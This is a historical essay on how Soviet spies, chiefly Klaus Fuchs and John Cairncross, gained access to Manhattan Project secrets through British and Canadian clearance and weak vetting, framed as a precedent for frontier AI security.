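# How Soviet Spies Entered the Manhattan Project Through Its Allies and Its Screening, and What This Suggests for Frontier AI

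## The bomb programme, its three countries and what it kept secret

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The United States led it, with Britain and Canada as partners, and the US Army ran it from 1942 to 1946 through a new engineering command, the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. The Soviet Union was fighting on the same side but had no part in the project. It still obtained the project's main secrets from people whom one or another of the partners had admitted. This section explains what was hard about making a bomb, what each partner knew, and whom the project's security officers were trying to keep out.

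### Two routes to a bomb

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, it can split the nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of the right material (a critical mass) comes together fast enough, this chain reaction grows into an explosion. Two materials can be used this way, and they pose very different problems.

One bomb fuel is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which inhibits the chain reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a very small difference in mass. The Americans tried several methods, which the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The Manhattan Project*. The two largest were gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through a porous barrier repeatedly, and electromagnetic separation, which bends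 streams of uranium ions with powerful magnets. Once a country has enough enriched uranium, the weapon is fairly simple. A "gun-type" bomb uses ordinary explosive to shoot one piece of uranium down a barrel into another.

The other material is plutonium, an artificial element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor. Because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel, which is much easier than separating isotopes. But in the summer of 1944, the first reactor-made samples turned out to contain a contaminating isotope whose stray neutrons would start the reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, causing it to fizzle. A plutonium bomb needed a much faster method, and the candidate was implosion, in which a sphere of shaped explosive charges, or "lenses", goes off all at once and squeezes a ball of plutonium to more than twice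 its normal density. That kind of explosives engineering had almost no precedent, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around it. His staff trusted the gun-type design enough to do without a full test, but they were not confident in implosion, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

The knowledge behind these weapons was hard to get for different reasons, and for some time the difficulty was believing that a bomb was feasible. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in March 1940 that a reasonably small mass of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study of the bomb as a precedent for artificial intelligence and other transformative technologies, finds that the Americans went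 two years without considering a bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that works, until the British told them. German Army Ordnance reviewed the question in early 1942, judged a bomb technically possible, and declined to fund one. Knowing that the United States was building a bomb in earnest was therefore valuable, even without any of the physics.

Producing the fissile material mostly took money and labour. By Ord's figures, separating uranium isotopes took about 60 per cent of the project's budget, and the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route. Knowledge of how to produce such material is held in plants and trained people at least as much as in documents. *Loose Talk* (Shapin 2021) quotes Winston Churchill making this point to the House of Commons in November 1945. He said that production methods were what the Americans ought to guard, and that handing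 them over "would not be an affair of scientists or diplomats sending over formulas".

Churchill's description fits implosion poorly. According to Ord, the main difficulty of the plutonium bomb was in the concepts and technique of implosion, while the plutonium itself was comparatively cheap to make. It took a great concentration of talent to find a design that worked but much less to describe it afterwards, and a physicist in the right group could do much of that on paper.

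### Where the work went on

At its peak the project employed more than 125,000 people directly, and turnover was so high that about half a million Americans worked on it at some point. Wellerstein counts several hundred sites, including more than two dozen universities. Columbia, Chicago, Berkeley and other universities hosted early research. The project cost $2 billion in the money of the day. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, accounted for 63 per cent of that, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, for about 21 per cent. Private firms did much of the work at both sites. DuPont built and ran Hanford. Kellex, a company that the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up for the job, designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and Union Carbide operated it.

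Los Alamos, on a remote plateau in New Mexico, accounted for only about 4 per cent of the spending and ended the war with a little over 2,500 people, but the bomb's design came together there. It was the obvious place for a single informant to learn the most about how the weapon worked. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, nevertheless cautions against concluding that all the secrets were there. He argues that fascination with the Los Alamos spies leads people to overrate that laboratory's work at the expense of Oak Ridge.

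### Britain, Canada and the Quebec Agreement

A British committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, took up the Frisch–Peierls calculation and reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. By September Churchill and his chiefs of staff had agreed to pursue it. This made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The programme took the cover name Tube Alloys. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest.

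A year later the British lacked the steel and skilled men for even a pilot separation plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, offered cooperation, but the Americans showed little enthusiasm. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), an account by a British defence scientist, suggests that they probably no longer expected anything useful from Britain. The Army's new security rules had also limited the exchange of information to two topics, gaseous diffusion and heavy water (a substance that slows neutrons in some reactors). Churchill raised the matter with Roosevelt early in 1943, at first without effect. A meeting in London that July made a settlement possible, and the two leaders signed it at Quebec on 19 August.

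In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Neither would "communicate any information about Tube Alloys to third parties except by mutual consent". Britain let the President set the terms on which it might share in any post-war industrial advantages. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work. British and American scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully, but they would share information on the design and running of large plants only under special arrangements that the committee approved.

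The United States gained experienced scientists, control over commercial benefits after the war and a British promise of silence. Britain regained access to a project it could not have matched, and gained knowledge that shaped its own bomb programme after the war. Fakley compares British spending of about half a million pounds in 1943 with an American estimate already above a billion dollars. Groves often praised the British contribution and added that the United States could have managed without it.

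The third-party rule covered the Soviet Union, so either government could veto any official disclosure to Moscow. The agreement has no article on personnel. It sets no common standard for deciding who could be trusted with the secrets, and gives neither government a right to inspect the other's checks on its own people.

Canada did not sign, but its minister C. D. Howe sat on the committee. Churchill sent the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy of the signed articles the same day, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). Canada also hosted a laboratory in Montreal, where British, Canadian and refugee scientists worked on heavy-water reactors. Wellerstein treats this research as part of the British contribution, while Brown calls the laboratory part of the Manhattan Project. For security purposes it was both, because it was on Canadian soil and had many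 British staff but belonged to an American-led programme.

James Chadwick, the senior British scientist in North America, concluded that Britain should drop any idea of a wartime project at home and send its people to help the Americans. About 35 joined the team at Berkeley. The group at Los Alamos, later known as the British Mission, was smaller, and sources differ on its size. Fakley names 19 members and separately counts two consultants, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and the British physicist Sir Geoffrey Taylor. *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, by the laboratory's archivist Angie Piccolo (2023), also gives 19, but includes Chadwick, Bohr and Bohr's son Aage, none of whom is among Fakley's 19. Adding those three and Taylor to Fakley's 19 makes 23, which is probably how other accounts arrive at about two dozen.

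Where these people worked mattered more than how many they were. The laboratory assigned them to existing American groups, except those that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Most worked on implosion and bomb assembly. One, James Tuck, suggested the explosive lenses, and six headed joint groups. Several were refugees from continental Europe, including Peierls and a younger German physicist, Klaus Fuchs. The Americans had admitted Fuchs on Britain's word, and he was already a Soviet source.

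### Fences, censors and the need to know

Distance was the first protection. Groves and his advisers wanted bomb design kept away from university campuses in big cities, and at Oppenheimer's suggestion they took over a boys' school at Los Alamos. John Raper, a Cleveland newspaper columnist, heard about the site on holiday and in March 1944 published an article describing riflemen at the gate, jeeps in front of and behind each visitor's car, and mounted soldiers patrolling the fence. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article and corrects its claim that hardly anyone could leave. Staff shopped in Santa Fe, thousands of local construction workers had been inside, and the town had long known that some scientific project was under way there.

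Inside the fence, security officers read mail and listened to telephone calls. The Army built its own counterintelligence force for the project, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena, while the FBI kept some responsibilities.

Groves called compartmentalisation, the rule that people learn only what their own task requires, "the very heart of security". At Oak Ridge, women at control panels turned dials in response to changing readings without knowing that they were steering uranium ions. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Shapin reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon.

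Los Alamos was the exception to the project's usual rule of compartmentalisation. Oppenheimer told Groves that scientists who could not talk across specialities would not solve the problems in front of them, and he won the argument. The laboratory held regular colloquia where its leading scientists shared results and difficulties. This was very likely right for the physics, because the implosion problem needed theorists, explosives experts and metallurgists at once. But it meant that the project relaxed its rule at the site with the most secrets, and relied there on the fence and on the reliability of everyone inside it.

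### Whom the secrecy was for

*Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes what the programme's leaders wanted from its security system. They wanted to keep the Axis powers ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons, to avoid giving Germany a reason to speed up its own work or send spies and saboteurs, and to achieve surprise when the bomb was ready. These aims concern the enemy and leave out the Soviet Union, but the same history records that the leaders assumed the Soviets too would learn of the programme sooner or later and spy on it. It also records that in 1943 Groves had Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, investigate suspected Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley.

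According to Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, which Shapin's essay reviews, the project was kept secret from the Axis, from the Soviet Union, which was an ally, and from Congress and the American public. Groves said that the American interest was to keep as much knowledge as possible from "all other nations", which Wellerstein thinks included Britain. The fear at home was that elected politicians who learned what the bomb was costing might decide it was a waste and stop it. Groves counted only seven members of Congress who had been officially told, and Harry Truman did not learn the secret until he became president.

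These aims called for somewhat different precautions. Keeping the bomb from Congress and the newspapers meant guarding against loose talk, and the project put a lot of effort into that. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) cites the project's declassified security history for its count of more than 1,500 leak investigations. Most of the leaks the Army's investigators found came from carelessness or ignorance. A disciplined informant who never gossiped would have been hard for such a system to notice, and Shapin writes that Groves worried more about careless leaks than about Soviet spies.

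From 1941 the Soviet Union was an ally of both Britain and the United States. It was doing the largest share of the fighting against Germany on land and receiving American weapons, vehicles and food under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officials had open and legitimate business in American cities. A scientist with Soviet sympathies could tell himself that he was helping an ally that his own government was also helping. Yet Britain and the United States did not intend to share the bomb with the Soviet Union. When Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to be open about it to avoid an arms race, they refused. Their joint note of September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

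Three governments, hundreds of sites and many contractors held pieces of the secret. A familiar explanation of the breach is that the project was only as safe as its worst-protected member, and that the Soviets got in there. British vetting, the Montreal laboratory and the hurried hiring of American staff are all plausible weak points. But there were also spies at Los Alamos, which seems a less likely weak point because it had guards and censors. Wellerstein points out that Groves's security forces caught none of the spies there, despite reading mail and tapping telephones. The weak point may have been a partner whose word the others took too readily, or it may have been the best-guarded site itself, where anyone who had been admitted could learn so much. The question is whether the secrets left through the weakest parties and, if so, in what respect those parties were weak.

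## How the United States accepted Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs worked on the American bomb from December 1943 to June 1946, first in New York and then at Los Alamos, and the Manhattan Engineer District never looked into his past. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee of Congress that oversaw the post-war programme, reports that Britain certified that Fuchs could be trusted. The District accepted this without further inquiry, as it did for the other scientists Britain sent. This practice is called reciprocal clearance, in which a government admits a partner's staff on the partner's word that it has cleared them. The value of that word depends on how well the partner checked its staff, and Britain had checked Fuchs several times.

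### A German Communist in British physics

Fuchs was born in 1911 in Rüsselsheim, near Frankfurt. His father was a Lutheran pastor who became a Quaker and a well-known Social Democrat. The fullest American account of Fuchs's early life is an internal review the FBI compiled in 1950, after his arrest, from British information and his own statements. He studied mathematics and physics at Leipzig, where he joined the Social Democrats, and then at Kiel, where he broke with them and became an open Communist. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, he learned he faced arrest and went underground. He later said the Communist Party had ordered him abroad to finish his studies because Germany would need technically trained people after the revolution.

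He reached England that September. Nevill Mott, a young professor of theoretical physics at Bristol, took him on as a doctoral student, and in 1937 Fuchs moved to Edinburgh to work under Max Born, another refugee from Germany. He stayed active in politics. When FBI agents questioned him in prison in 1950, he told them that at Bristol he had worked for a committee helping the Spanish Republic and gone to meetings of a society for cultural relations with the Soviet Union. From Edinburgh he had arranged for leaflets to be sent into Germany for the German Communist Party. The party's underground section in England counted him as a member.

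At the start of the war, Britain exempted Fuchs from the restrictions on enemy aliens because he was a refugee from Nazi oppression. The exemption ended with the German advance of 1940, when the government interned nearly all Germans in the country. It sent Fuchs to the Isle of Man and then to a camp in Canada. Edinburgh University asked for him back, and he landed at Liverpool in January 1941. By May he was in Birmingham, working for Rudolf Peierls on the uranium bomb. According to his confession, he took the job without knowing what it was, and decided to inform the Soviet Union when he found out.

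### What the British checks asked

The first warning about Fuchs came in 1934, soon after he arrived in Britain, when the German consul in Bristol reported that he was a Communist. British officials discounted the report because the information came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. Clement Attlee, who was prime minister when Fuchs was arrested, still defended that decision in March 1950, telling the House of Commons that "the Gestapo accused everybody of being a Communist".

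This position was defensible. The Nazi government had an obvious motive for blackening a refugee's name, and a British official who acted on every such report would have been helping the Gestapo. But a source with a motive to lie can still be right, so the report needed an independent check. The Joint Committee's staff wrote that Britain had no way of making one. That is true of Kiel and Berlin, but much less so of Bristol and Edinburgh, where Fuchs had spent most of his adult life among people whom officials could have asked about him.

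In 1941 Peierls asked the authorities for permission to take on Fuchs. They told him to let Fuchs know as little as possible, which was difficult because Fuchs was a theorist doing the calculations. Fuchs started in May. The research blog Coldspur is very hostile to Peierls but works closely from the files of MI5, the British security service. Its post *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* finds that the formal checks were still open when Fuchs started and continued for months. It adds that the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which employed Fuchs, admitted that it had no qualms about taking a Communist if he could help to beat Hitler.

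The 1941 inquiry relied on the local police and on Peierls. According to *What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a study of the case's effect on British scientists, Fuchs was cleared despite MI5's concerns, and Peierls vouched for his trustworthiness. Peierls had recruited Fuchs, needed him, and took him in as a lodger. There is no need to suspect Peierls of bad faith, and MI5 later read Peierls's letters for months and found nothing of interest. He was the natural person to ask about Fuchs's physics, but he liked Fuchs and had too much at stake to be the main witness to his loyalty.

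A year later Fuchs applied to complete his naturalisation, and the Birmingham police checked him again. According to the FBI's summary, they found no political activity and reported that he confined himself to scientific research. He became a British subject in the summer of 1942. In 1943, before his planned move to America, some MI5 officers raised the old doubts, and others replied that he had not been politically active. Sir Hartley Shawcross, who prosecuted Fuchs in 1950, likewise said the earlier investigations had found no link with British members of the Communist Party and had shown a man absorbed in his research and "taking no active role in politics".

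These inquiries probably reported accurately on what they had looked for, but they had looked for the wrong things. Fuchs belonged to the German Communist Party in exile, so a search for British comrades would miss it. Shawcross said that the man who put Fuchs in touch with Soviet intelligence was a foreign Communist whom the British authorities had not recognised as one. The more serious problem was that the checks measured political activity, when the danger was that he would pass on secrets. Someone secretly handing over documents has good reason to avoid political meetings and keep his opinions to himself. Such a test is more likely to catch a harmless enthusiast than a disciplined agent, and each further year of quiet work made Fuchs look safer. The Joint Committee's staff noticed that he had a reputation for obeying security rules scrupulously and that he quietly avoided talking politics.

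In May 1941 Fuchs had not yet begun spying, so officials could have discovered only where his loyalties lay, which they already knew to some extent. Kassimeris and Price write that during the war the authorities cleared a significant number of scientists with Communist beliefs whom they would have refused in peacetime. Britain needed physicists, and from June 1941 the Soviet Union was an ally. Clearing Fuchs was therefore partly a lapse and partly a deliberate decision to accept what officials thought was a small risk because they considered the work urgent.

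The Americans never heard about the bargain. In notes from 1944, MI5 took the view that Fuchs was safer in America than in Britain, and that his leanings should not be mentioned to the American authorities. The notes became public when the MI5 files were released in 2003. As Reynolds reported for the BBC in *How atom spy slipped security net* (2003), the files show "time after time" that Fuchs had not been properly investigated, despite the information from Germany. The 1944 notes also point to a failure that better investigation would not have fixed. MI5 had a doubt about Fuchs, judged that it did not matter, and kept it from the Americans, who were relying on its judgement. An American official who read that a man was "cleared" could not tell whether the British had found nothing against him or had found something and accepted the risk.

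### An assurance for the whole mission

On 20 November 1943 General George Strong, the head of US Army intelligence, asked the State Department to speed up the visas for Fuchs and other British scientists because the group was due to leave England by the 22nd. Their troopship reached Norfolk, Virginia, in early December with eighty civilian passengers. FBI officers gave them all the routine interview for arrivals. The Norfolk office reported that nobody had investigated the passengers beforehand and that the interviews had given no reason to investigate them.

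The FBI found the basis for Fuchs's admission to the Manhattan Project in the records of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that inherited the project's work and papers in 1947. The British Supply Mission in North America had assured General Groves that British security had cleared every member of the mission before the journey, and Groves accepted this. According to the Joint Committee, the Manhattan District had Britain's written assurance that Fuchs was loyal and trustworthy, and did not ask about the evidence or procedure behind it "because the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation". According to the FBI's review, the District never requested an investigation of Fuchs or any other member of the British Mission.

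In March 1944 the FBI asked who belonged to the British Mission, and the Manhattan District replied with a list that included Fuchs. In August the District told the FBI that he was moving to Los Alamos. But the FBI had agreed with the Army to investigate people on the project only at the Army's request, and the Army never asked it to investigate Fuchs.

The clearance mattered so much because the other controls relied on it. Karl Cohen, who led the theoretical work on gaseous diffusion at Columbia University, described those controls to the Joint Committee in 1951. Discussions with the British took place inside restricted areas, and to enter, a visitor needed a pass that listed the people he could see, the subjects he could discuss and the dates on which he could come. Cohen insisted that none of the Americans who talked to Fuchs had done anything improper. These controls were strict, but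 they only kept approved visitors to their approved subjects. On 22 December 1943, less than three weeks after he landed, Fuchs attended a meeting, chaired by Groves, at which the leading scientists and contractors reviewed the whole design of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant and discussed whether it could work.

Cohen also pointed out that compartmentalisation kept most American scientists inside one branch of the project, but Britain did not apply the rule to its theoretical physicists, who worked on all of them. He thought that by the end of 1943 Fuchs had an overall picture comparable to that of the most responsible Americans. But Brian Cathcart, a historian of the British bomb, believes that in the summer of 1944 Fuchs still knew nothing of implosion, plutonium's use in weapons or the Hanford reactors. Cohen was writing from memory after the arrest, when he knew Fuchs was a spy, and may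 have credited him with too much knowledge. Either way, Britain used its own rules to decide whom to clear and what they could know, and the United States took both on trust.

### The move to Los Alamos

The surviving correspondence suggests that Fuchs did not scheme to reach Los Alamos, where the bomb was being developed. By the summer of 1944 the British group in New York was breaking up, and its members had to decide where Fuchs should go next. On 19 June officials in London asked Peierls, who was now at Los Alamos, whether Fuchs should come home to work on a British project. Peierls replied that he should if the project was serious, though Los Alamos would welcome him. On 8 July the officials answered that Los Alamos should take precedence.

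James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists in America, disagreed. He saw Fuchs in Washington on 14 July and wrote to Peierls the same day. *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs* (1944) reports that Fuchs believed he had a special contribution to make in England, whereas at Los Alamos he would be "one of a number" and could make no real difference. Chadwick shared this view. But if Los Alamos asked for Fuchs and Groves approved, Chadwick would have to consent, because keeping him back for work that could not affect the war would cause resentment and damage relations with the United States. He therefore wanted to keep Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, from making the request. If Groves raised the matter, Bethe was to say that Fuchs would not be especially useful there. Peierls was to arrange this tactfully, "by suggestion rather than direct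 action".

Chadwick's argument failed. In late July a colleague in New York still expected Fuchs to go home, but on 4 August the British office in Washington confirmed his transfer to Los Alamos, where he arrived ten days later. Cathcart, who supplied the letter for publication and wrote a commentary on it, could not explain the reversal. Much of the explanation is probably London's telegram of 8 July, which put Los Alamos first and which Chadwick was arguing against.

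Fuchs's own motives are harder to determine. Cathcart suggests that he may have thought the interesting physics was finished, feared that he could not get information out of New Mexico, or even wanted to stop spying. The last idea appeals to Cathcart, who has some grounds for it, because Fuchs later said that he had at first meant to pass on only his own work. But a single letter, reporting at second hand what Fuchs chose to tell his superior, cannot settle the question. The letter does show that neither Fuchs nor Chadwick was pressing for the transfer, and it does not mention security. Chadwick and his colleagues treated the move as a question of manpower and diplomacy. It took Fuchs from work on a single production process to the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the Americans did not examine his clearance when he moved.

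### The Commission keeps the practice

Wartime haste explains much of this, but the practice continued after the war. The Atomic Energy Commission took charge on 1 January 1947, under a law that required the FBI to investigate anyone who was to have access to "restricted data", the legal term for secret atomic information. But the law let people whom the Manhattan District had already approved keep their access while the FBI investigated them.

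On 22 October 1947 an official of the British Commonwealth Scientific Office in Washington wrote to Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, to ask for a clearance for Fuchs. Fuchs was by then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment, and was due to attend a conference about which wartime secrets the three countries could release. Wilson granted the clearance on 7 November. The FBI found no sign that the Commission had even submitted Fuchs's name for a check against FBI files. The FBI believed that, under the law, the Commission could let the old clearance stand for the moment but should have asked for an investigation at once.

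The Commission had a partial defence, because the conference was limited to information that all the participating governments already shared. Robert Bacher, a physicist who was a commissioner at the time and attended the conference, told the Joint Committee he was quite sure Fuchs had heard nothing about weapons that he did not know from Los Alamos. When Fuchs went on to the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, the rules allowed him to discuss only unclassified and declassified work. Walter Zinn, the laboratory's director, reported that a guard walked Fuchs in from the gate and that Fuchs left after an hour and ten minutes. As in New York, the Americans controlled the visit with some care but took Fuchs himself on trust.

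This was settled policy, not an oversight. The FBI could not recall any case in which the Commission had asked it to investigate a British or Canadian scientist. Days after Fuchs's arrest in February 1950, the FBI asked the Commission what its rule was. Wilson answered that it had been to "accept British and Canadian investigations and clearances of their own personnel", just as those countries accepted American ones. This reciprocity helps to explain why the practice lasted. If Washington had demanded to see the evidence behind a British clearance, London could have demanded the same for American scientists.

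In March 1950 the FBI proposed to the Attorney General that any foreign security service clearing a person should send its findings in a written report, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire for the FBI to see. If this modest rule had existed in 1943, MI5 would have had to include the consul's report in its written findings or deliberately leave it out.

### Who was to blame

On the day the arrest became public, Groves said in a statement, later reprinted by the Joint Committee, that the British government had vouched for Fuchs's "responsibility, discretion, and loyalty", as it had for every member of the mission. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he wrote that accepting Fuchs had been a mistake, but that he could not see how he might have avoided it without insulting America's main ally. He had also come to believe that the British had never investigated Fuchs at all,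 which he attributed to an official attitude that no Englishman, even a naturalised one, could commit treason.

Attlee had given the British reply in the Commons on 6 March 1950. He said the security services had made "all the proper inquiries" each time Fuchs changed his post, and there had been nothing to bring against him. He also said that nothing had supported the Gestapo's charge, then or later. Attlee argued that Britain could not have found out about such a man without a totalitarian secret police, and that no blame attached to the wartime government, his own government or any official.

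The British had looked into Fuchs repeatedly, though badly, so Groves was wrong that they had done nothing. Attlee was also wrong that there was nothing to find, and finding it would not have taken a secret police. Born, who employed Fuchs for years, wrote in his memoirs that Fuchs "never concealed" that he was a Communist. He recalled Fuchs as passionately pro-Russian during the Soviet war with Finland, when the rest of the department sided with the Finns. Mott remembered meetings of the cultural relations society at which the members acted out Stalin's treason trials, and Fuchs played the prosecutor with a cold venom that surprised Mott in so quiet a man. Coldspur, which collects these recollections, also quotes the biochemist Max Perutz, who had been interned with Fuchs. When Perutz mentioned Attlee's claim to a physicist friend, the friend replied that he and Fuchs had been in the same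 Communist cell at Bristol.

These memories are best read with some caution, because people set them down long afterwards, when they knew Fuchs had been a spy. Others remembered him differently. Bethe, who was at Bristol for some months in 1934, told FBI agents that Fuchs had kept out of political discussions and seemed to have no political leanings. Still, Born knew Fuchs well and was an obvious person for an investigator to see.

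Groves's defence that he could not have asked for more without giving offence is stronger, because the Quebec Agreement gave him no right to inspect British vetting and he needed the men at once. But it is weakened by the July 1944 letter from Chadwick, the senior British scientist in America, who thought that withholding one physicist might seriously harm relations with Groves. If the British were that anxious to keep Groves content, they would have found it hard to refuse him a page on each man's history. That page might have been evasive, given what MI5 was writing in its own notes that year, but Groves does not seem to have asked for one.

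The FBI had an interest in the argument too. It completed its review soon after a bitter quarrel with MI5 over when its agents could interview Fuchs, and it suited the FBI to be able to show that nobody had asked it to investigate him. The Joint Committee agrees with the FBI on that central fact. But the review also shows what the FBI had in its own files.

### What an American check would have found

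Much of the case against the Americans depends on when they received the evidence. In the spring of 1941, before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, German security police drew up a list that included Klaus Fuchs, with his birthplace, his date of birth and the Gestapo office at Kiel. The FBI later described it as a list of Communists and Soviet agents. Allied forces captured the list, and the FBI's man in London sent a copy home on 15 June 1945. That was too late to affect the decisions to admit Fuchs in 1943 and to send him to Los Alamos in 1944. But the list reached the FBI a month before the first bomb test, and Fuchs stayed at the laboratory for another year. After the test, according to his courier Harry Gold, Fuchs worried that the British had reached Kiel before the Russians and would find his Gestapo file there. By then a version of the file's contents was already in Washington, but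 nobody there had connected it with him.

A second lead arrived in March 1946, from an address book that Canadian police had found while breaking up a Soviet spy ring. It belonged to Israel Halperin, a mathematician and former artillery officer whom they had arrested. A court later dismissed the charges against him. Halperin had befriended Fuchs while Fuchs was interned in Canada, and the book's several hundred names included Fuchs, listed as Born's assistant at Edinburgh, and his sister Kristel Heineman in Massachusetts. The FBI told its field offices to identify the people with American addresses. It made no attempt to investigate those with British addresses, because British intelligence also had the book. Fuchs was living at Los Alamos, but the book gave his old Edinburgh address, so the FBI left him to the British, whose clearance the United States had relied on when it admitted him.

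The Boston office looked at Fuchs's sister and then at her husband, Robert Heineman. An FBI source reported that in 1944 Heineman had been a registered member of the Communist Political Association, as the American Communist Party then called itself. The review does not give the date when the FBI learned this. Fuchs visited the couple at Christmas 1943, within weeks of arriving in the United States, and came away thinking that Heineman was a Communist or at least sympathetic. When Fuchs took leave from Los Alamos in February 1945, he filed an itinerary with the Army that gave his sister's house in Cambridge. On his return he stated that he had kept to it, which was true, but he had also met his Soviet contact at the house.

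One witness claimed that a check would have been easy. Albert Martin, a professor in Canada who had worked for an American Quaker organisation in Germany from 1936 to 1938, told the American consul in Hamilton in February 1950 that the Communist leanings of the Fuchs children had been very well known. He said that Fuchs's activities would have been apparent if the security authorities had asked any of the Quaker workers in Berlin. Martin was speaking in hindsight, and Fuchs had left Germany three years before Martin arrived. But Fuchs's father was a prominent Quaker, and a wartime investigator looking into the family could have thought to ask the Americans who had recently done Quaker work in Germany.

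Fuchs's American colleagues would have been much less help. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled only that when Peierls criticised the Russians, Fuchs would say there was another side. Martin Deutsch, who often had Fuchs to dinner, remembered arguments about whether scientists should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb if Washington would not. Almost everyone joined in, and Fuchs was the only person Deutsch could remember staying silent.

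An American check in the winter of 1943 might therefore have caught Fuchs or missed him. The FBI's files did not yet hold the German list or the address book, so success would have depended on someone taking an interest in the brother-in-law, finding the right Quakers or pressing the British for more information. By November 1947, when Wilson granted the clearance, the files held the list, the address book and information on the Communist brother-in-law, and a simple name check would very likely have found them. The FBI found all three together when it finally searched its records for Fuchs in September 1949. But Fuchs had left Los Alamos well before the 1947 clearance.

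Even a good check would have shown only that Fuchs was a Communist. MI5 watched him for several months in 1947, when he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers, and learned nothing. The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS* (1950), the catalogue entry for MI5's file on the prosecution, states that the final investigation produced no evidence of espionage either, and that the conviction rested solely on his confession. But a government can keep a man out of a laboratory without proving that he is a spy, if it has doubts about him and someone else can do the work. Bethe later called Fuchs one of the most valuable men in his division, so leaving him out would have been a loss. That loss was not apparent in July 1944, when Chadwick was looking for a respectable reason to keep him away from Los Alamos. MI5's doubts would have been such a reason, though an embarrassing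 one for Britain to give, and nothing in Chadwick's letter suggests that he had heard of them.

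## Soviet sources in Britain and Canada

Fuchs entered American laboratories on a British clearance. Other Soviet sources worked in British and Canadian-run offices and laboratories, and one of them was handing over atomic papers in 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed.

### Cairncross and the MAUD report

John Cairncross studied at Cambridge on a scholarship and entered the Foreign Office in 1936. Soviet intelligence recruited him at about that time through other Cambridge Communists. According to the Nuclear Museum, he moved to the Treasury in 1938 and to the Cabinet Office in 1940, where he became private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister in Churchill's government. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), Haynes, an American historian of espionage, explains that Hankey chaired a committee supervising the British atomic work and that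 his secretary could read every report that came in. Cairncross gained access to these papers through an ordinary civil service posting and never worked in a laboratory.

The most important of them was the MAUD report of July 1941, which the historian David Holloway describes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The MAUD committee estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, proposed a method of separating it, and thought the job would take roughly two or three years. A copy reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month Roosevelt heard the committee's conclusions from his science adviser.

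The Soviet government did nothing with the MAUD report for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's police and intelligence services, suspected that material this good was a trap. Stalin ordered a small uranium project in September 1942, prompted partly by separate intelligence about German work. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the project, read the report that autumn. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Two of those colleagues had calculated in 1941 that about ten kilograms of material would be enough, but the German invasion stopped their work before they could publish. The leak therefore gave Soviet physicists confidence in a result they were close to reaching themselves.

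The evidence against Cairncross comes mostly from the KGB, the Soviet civilian intelligence service, which had other names during the war. Burrell (1998), in *Did the fifth man hand the A-bomb secret to Russia?*, quotes a memorandum by Pavel Fitin, the wartime head of Soviet foreign intelligence, which names Cairncross as the source of the first atomic material at the end of 1941. A former KGB officer supplied the document, and the historian Donald Cameron Watt warned that it showed "what the KGB wants us to believe happened". In his autobiography, Cairncross admitted spying but said he had only helped the Russians against Hitler.

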